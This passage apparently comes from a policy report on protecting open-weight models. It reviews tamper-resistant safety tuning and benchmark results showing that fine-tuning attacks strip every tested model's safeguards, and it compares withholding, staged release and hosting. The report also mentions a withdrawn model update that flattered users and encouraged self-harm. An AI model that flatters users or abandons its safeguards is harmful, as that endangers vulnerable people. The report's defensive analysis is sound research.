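The 2024 paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand its rigorous tests, but later evaluations were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and less able. Casper and colleagues found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but that even the best defences last only several hundred when other teams test them.

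In the broadest test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 configurations of each kind on each model. Five of the models had extra defences, including TAR. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test, because a broken model can comply without being useful.

Every model lost its safeguards to at least one attack. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means full help. A skilled attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result is the right measure for a public release. It may understate how well a defence works against a beginner who tries one method and gives up, and nobody has measured how many people do this.

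The defences may also keep operators from removing safeguards by accident. An operator who retrains a model on harmless data isn't looking for its weakest point, so a defence that survives a few hundred training steps might be enough. A developer would also need to know whether the defence makes legitimate retraining harder for that operator.

Making safety tuning resistant to retraining doesn't protect it if it is stored in a detachable adapter, because anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without the adapter. A developer who wants both resistant safeguards and an adjustable strength setting has to put the safeguards in the main weights and use the adapter only for adjustments on top of them.

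### Withholding, staging and hosting

The remaining safeguards control who gets the weights and when. A developer can withhold the untuned model by merging the tuning into the weights and publishing only the merged file. The model's knowledge stays in place, however, so this offers far less protection than filtering the training data against someone willing to retrain the model.

A staged release starts with limited access and widens it as the developer learns how people use the model. The developer still controls the model and can therefore correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The update flattered users, and outsiders found that it also encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not similarly withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

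Two developers recently waited before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro only through its own services for less than two weeks, and announced on the first day when it would publish the weights. That leaves little time to discover misuse, and a fixed date makes it awkward for the developer to act on what it finds. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders more time, but by September a start-up was selling a version without refusals.

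Some designs lie between hosting and publication. The developer can publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody else can run the model without that server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and that little is known about large ones. Constantly exchanging data with the server also slows the model. Another option is to publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

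| Arrangement | Misuse it stops | Cost to legitimate users | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the tuned model, withhold the untuned one | Removing or reversing the tuning by changing s | No adjustable strength, and researchers can't compare the two versions | How many misusers give up instead of retraining or finding a stripped copy |
| Staged release | Misuse that the developer detects and fixes before publication | Delay, and early access only for some | How long a trial must last to reveal serious misuse |
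| Hosted access only | Changing s beyond the server's limits, and private retraining | Fees, less privacy, no offline use and less independent research | How much harm gets through by rewording requests |

A developer can combine these arrangements. If it has managed to separate some knowledge from the rest of the model, it can publish the general model without that knowledge, host the complete model for approved users, and offer everyone a strength setting for tone. The release test still applies to the published model, with the setting at its worst value and relevant documents in the prompt.
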